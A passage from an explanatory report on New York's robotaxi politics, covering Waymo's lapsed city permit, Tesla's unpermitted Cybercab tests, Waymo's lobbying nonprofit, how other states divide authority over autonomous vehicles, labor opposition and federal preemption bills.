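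When reporters asked Mamdani that month whether he would renew the city permit if the state renewed its own, he did not say yes or no. According to Gizmodo's *Waymo Has Stopped Testing Its Robotaxis in New York City*, he said that Waymo would find a city government "committed to delivering for the workers who keep the city running" and that taxi drivers had worked toward a middle-class life only to lose it. His transportation department told The City that public safety was its top priority for tests and that any policy would "center workers and their well-being."

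Some later accounts described the permits' expiration as a refusal. The Transport Workers Union (TWU) newsletter credited Mamdani with "denying Waymo's ability to operate autonomously," and Popa (2026) wrote in *New York City has defeated Waymo* that he had declined to renew the permit. The City, which the union cites as its source, reported only that the permits had expired. Zipper (2026) came closer to that report when he wrote in *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype* that Mamdani was showing "no eagerness" to revive the test.

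In late May, the state budget extended the testing law to 2028, so the law's lapse was no longer an obstacle. Waymo had said it would review its plans for the city if the law was extended. In September, Jefferson reported that the company still had no current city permit. Either Waymo had not asked for one or the city had not agreed.

Mamdani's answer was about drivers' incomes, so a better crash record would probably not change his mind. An offer that protected drivers might change it, and some terms, such as paying medallion owners, would be popular with the people he campaigned beside. A new test with safety operators would not take fares from any driver, so he could object to it only as a step toward driverless service.

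The test settled little. Waymo told Khalifeh that it had driven thousands of autonomous miles, sent the city ten reports and met with transportation officials more than 20 times. But it declined to share its findings with the news site The City, so the public knows little about the test except that no collisions were reported. The test would have been more useful to everyone else if the permit had required Waymo to publish its results.

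### Tesla's cars without a permit

Tesla showed how much the city's authority depends on the definition of an autonomous vehicle when New Yorkers began noticing its two-seat Cybercabs in Manhattan and Brooklyn in September 2026. In other states the Cybercab carries passengers with no driver or steering wheel, but the ones in New York had a steering wheel and a person in the driver's seat, and they were not taking passengers.

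The city's transportation department told Khalifeh that Tesla did not need a permit because it was testing "Level 2" automation, a driver-assistance system that a person must watch constantly. Waymo's system is Level 4, meaning it can do all the driving itself within set conditions. Officials learned of the Cybercabs when they saw them on the street, and then contacted Tesla.

The distinction makes sense for an ordinary car with lane-keeping assistance, but less sense when a company is using the same model to build a driverless taxi service. The company that described its system as fully autonomous had to apply for permits and file reports, while the one that called its system driver assistance did not have to tell the city anything. The one-hand rule presumably still applied to the person in the Cybercab, since Tesla had no approved test.

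Bruce Schaller, a transportation analyst who studied Uber's growth in the city, told Khalifeh that Tesla might be trying to build public support before regulators could act, though he called this speculation. Tesla was also hiring "AI safety operators" in Queens and Buffalo at $25 to $30 an hour. Waymo's spokesman said the arrival of more companies showed the need for "a rigorous framework." Such a framework would benefit Waymo if it held Tesla to the standards Waymo already meets, but the city also has good reason to want one.

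### The campaign for a new law

In late 2025, before Hochul announced her pilot, Waymo offered her the $20 million fund for displaced drivers in return for legislation allowing robotaxis, according to a New York Times report that Vital City describes. Waymo made the offer to the governor rather than to the drivers' groups, which might have asked for much more but could have helped the company win votes.

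After the withdrawal, Waymo paid for a broader campaign. A Better Road Forward, a nonprofit that may lobby, began in mid-September with Waymo's money and what the company called "advice and support." It plans to hold community events, buy advertising and collect testimonials. Jefferson lists its advisory board:

- Basil Seggos, the chair, a former state environmental commissioner
- Christine Quinn, a former speaker of the New York City Council, who runs a nonprofit for homeless families
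- Mark Schroeder, the former motor vehicles commissioner
- the Reverend Mark Blue of the Buffalo NAACP, a civil rights group
- Kenny Burgos, a former Bronx Assembly member, who leads a trade group for apartment owners
- Julie Samuels of Tech:NYC, a policy group that technology companies support

Three of the six have held state office or served in the legislature, and Blue can speak for the group upstate. According to Ramsay (2026) in *Early Addition*, Quinn argues that driverless taxis would be safer for vulnerable women. This claim is separate from the one about crashes, and to test it, researchers would need to compare assaults and harassment per ride, including those by strangers outside the car or by other passengers.

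None of the six represents drivers. Schroeder wants to talk with unions, but those he dealt with at the DMV represent state employees, whose jobs robotaxis do not threaten. The groups that fought the pilot would want to know what their members would get. Nessen reported that month that Bhairavi Desai of the Taxi Workers Alliance saw Uber as a threat to drivers' working conditions, but robotaxis as a threat to "the idea of this job at all."

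Waymo's spokesman told Jefferson that the cars should operate under "a statewide framework." That could mean Cooney's approach, which would bar most local rules, or a state law that let cities set some rules of their own. The difference will matter to the street-safety groups that asked in February for local councils to have the final say.

Hochul won re-election on 3 November, defeating Bruce Blakeman, according to Associated Press' *Democrat Kathy Hochul wins reelection for governor in New York* (2026). The election and the insurance fight, two of the pressures that probably influenced her in February, are now over. She does not appear to have announced a new robotaxi plan by early December, but that is weak evidence of her intentions, because she announced the last one only in January and the state constitution gives her until 1 February to submit a budget in the year after an election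 for governor.

She has less need to act this time because the testing law does not need renewing until April 2028. Bills that have not passed will also expire when the legislature's two-year session ends in December, so Cooney, Hoylman-Sigal's allies and the sponsors of the bill to require human drivers will all have to reintroduce their proposals in January.

### How other places divided the authority

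In Texas, the state decides, and the process is quick. Since 28 May 2026, companies have needed state authorization to run a commercial driverless service, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. An applicant mostly attests that its cars can obey traffic law, stop safely after a failure and record data. The state charges no fee, and the authorization never expires. Cooney had warned about Tesla running in Texas without a permit, and the new requirement largely addressed that concern.

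Taking an authorization away is harder. The department acts when a vehicle's operation has caused serious injury, or is likely to. It must first give the company time to fix the problem, and the company can then ask for a review and a hearing. If the hearing is not held within 60 days, the company gets its authorization back. Texas cities can enforce traffic law against the cars but have been unable to make their own rules for them since 2017.

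California also decides at the state level, but through two agencies, as Torque News notes. The Department of Motor Vehicles approves the vehicles, and the Public Utilities Commission approves the passenger service. In August 2023 the commission let Waymo and Cruise charge for rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, over the objections of city officials, who could not veto the decision. Two months later the motor vehicles department suspended Cruise's driverless cars after one dragged a pedestrian. Having two agencies gave the state another chance to stop a dangerous service.

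The District of Columbia has no state government above it, so its council can write both kinds of rule, although Congress can overturn them. On 1 May, Charles Allen, who chairs the council's transportation committee, and two colleagues introduced the *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (Council of the District of Columbia, 2026). It sets the same application fees as Hochul's bill, $1 million at first and $500,000 for later applications, but adds many of the terms her critics wanted.

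A company would need at least 180 days and 250,000 miles of testing in the District before it could apply. Eight cars each driving 100 miles a day would take more than ten months to cover that distance. An approved company would pay another $5 million for a three-year permit, and fleets could not exceed 200 cars until 2028. To expand after that, a company would have to explain how it would park its cars, limit empty driving and serve all eight wards.

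For a company with 200 cars, the two initial fees come to $30,000 a car, before the bill's mileage tax. Waymo could probably afford that, but a small local firm could not. In return, companies would get more certainty than Hochul offered. The city would aim to decide within 90 days and could refuse a permit only for specific reasons, such as an unreasonable risk to public safety. A risk is unreasonable if it is greater than the risk an average competent human driver poses, so the crash comparison would matter directly to the decision.

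In Illinois, Representative Kam Buckner proposed a pilot with a limited number of cars, which is closer to what Hochul's office described than to the text of her bill. The bill was still in the House Rules Committee on 16 November, the day before the legislature's fall session opened, according to *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* (Shepherd, 2026). People have been driving Waymo's vehicles around Chicago since February to map the streets.

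The arguments in Illinois are much like New York's. The service workers' union SEIU estimates that each autonomous vehicle replaces about four jobs. One robotaxi can carry the rides of only two or three app cars, though drivers sometimes share a car. The Active Transportation Alliance, which campaigns for walking, cycling and transit, thinks robotaxis could help on Chicago's South and West Sides, where trains and buses are sparse. It also wants cities to have some control.

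In 2025, Boston's city council considered an ordinance requiring a human safety operator in every autonomous vehicle. The state could have made the ordinance moot by legalizing driverless ride-hailing, but the Massachusetts governor's office dropped that plan.

### Where labor opposition worked

Unions and drivers' groups have been most successful in states where robotaxis needed a new law. In New York, Massachusetts and, at least until mid-November, Illinois, they only had to keep a bill from passing, and a bill fails if a committee never votes on it or the governor withdraws the proposal.

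Opponents have had less success where companies already had a legal way to operate. California has strong unions and a Democratic legislature, but a 2012 law there allowed for driverless cars long before there was a service to oppose. The Teamsters later persuaded legislators to pass bills requiring a person in heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one in 2023 and a similar one in 2024. In Texas and Georgia, too, Waymo was carrying passengers before drivers could organize much resistance.

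Labor's success in New York does not necessarily mean that most legislators share its view. It partly reflects a rule about steering wheels that the legislature wrote decades ago for other reasons. If the legislature voted to allow driverless taxis, drivers could find that decision hard to reverse, because they would then be the ones who needed a new law.

Unions can also win laws that stop short of a ban. Last spring, SEIU helped pass an Illinois law that lets app drivers form a union. The law doesn't ban robotaxis, but it could give drivers a recognized organization to bargain for them if the state later allows robotaxis.

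### Bills in Congress

Congress could overrule both New York State and New York City. The SELF DRIVE Act would set national safety standards, preempt (override) state laws on autonomous vehicles and let manufacturers leave out steering wheels, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). An industry group that represents Waymo supported the bill, and unions resisted it.

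The bill advanced by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February, nine days before Hochul withdrew her pilot. Smart Cities Dive (2026) attributes the vote to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, but that committee has more than 50 members, so the vote must have been in a subcommittee. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her support and voted no. She still expected Congress to agree on a bipartisan law eventually.

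In the summer, Vital City described the SELF DRIVE Act as stalled in Congress since February. Its sponsors hoped to attach it to the federal highway funding bill, which Congress has to pass in some form. The House passed an earlier SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, but the Senate never did.

The highway bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, already had its own section on autonomous vehicles. The House transportation committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May. It would provide $580 billion over five years and create national rules for autonomous commercial vehicles, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Jacobin's *Congress Is Trying to Preempt State Robotruck Regulations* (2026) reported that the bill would stop states from setting safety standards for driverless trucks and buses. *The BUILD America 250 Act*, by the law firm Sidley, says more cautiously that the bill could preempt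 at least some state and local rules.

These provisions would probably not bring robotaxis to New York. Federal law generally defines a commercial motor vehicle as one that weighs more than 10,000 pounds or carries more than eight people for pay, and an ordinary robotaxi does neither. The larger risk for opponents was that Congress would add the SELF DRIVE Act to the same bill.

After the committee vote, the highway bill awaited a vote in the full House, according to *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee* (2026), from Congressman Vince Fong's office. The existing highway law was due to expire on 30 September, but Congress often extends such laws for months rather than finish a new one. In June, Holland & Knight was unsure whether the House committee would agree on broader rules for autonomous vehicles or the Senate would take them up before the end of the term.

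Vital City argues from this uncertainty that New York City should make a deal soon, because it could lose its power to set terms. The argument is reasonable, but the city cannot make the whole deal alone while state law requires a person in the car.

Even a federal law might not immediately allow driverless taxis in New York. The federal government traditionally regulates how manufacturers build cars, while states decide who may drive and under what traffic rules. New York could argue that the one-hand rule is a traffic rule and that a taxi license is a business regulation. Companies would answer that requiring a hand on the wheel effectively bans cars without one. Unless Congress addressed such rules explicitly, a court would have to decide whether the federal law overrode them.
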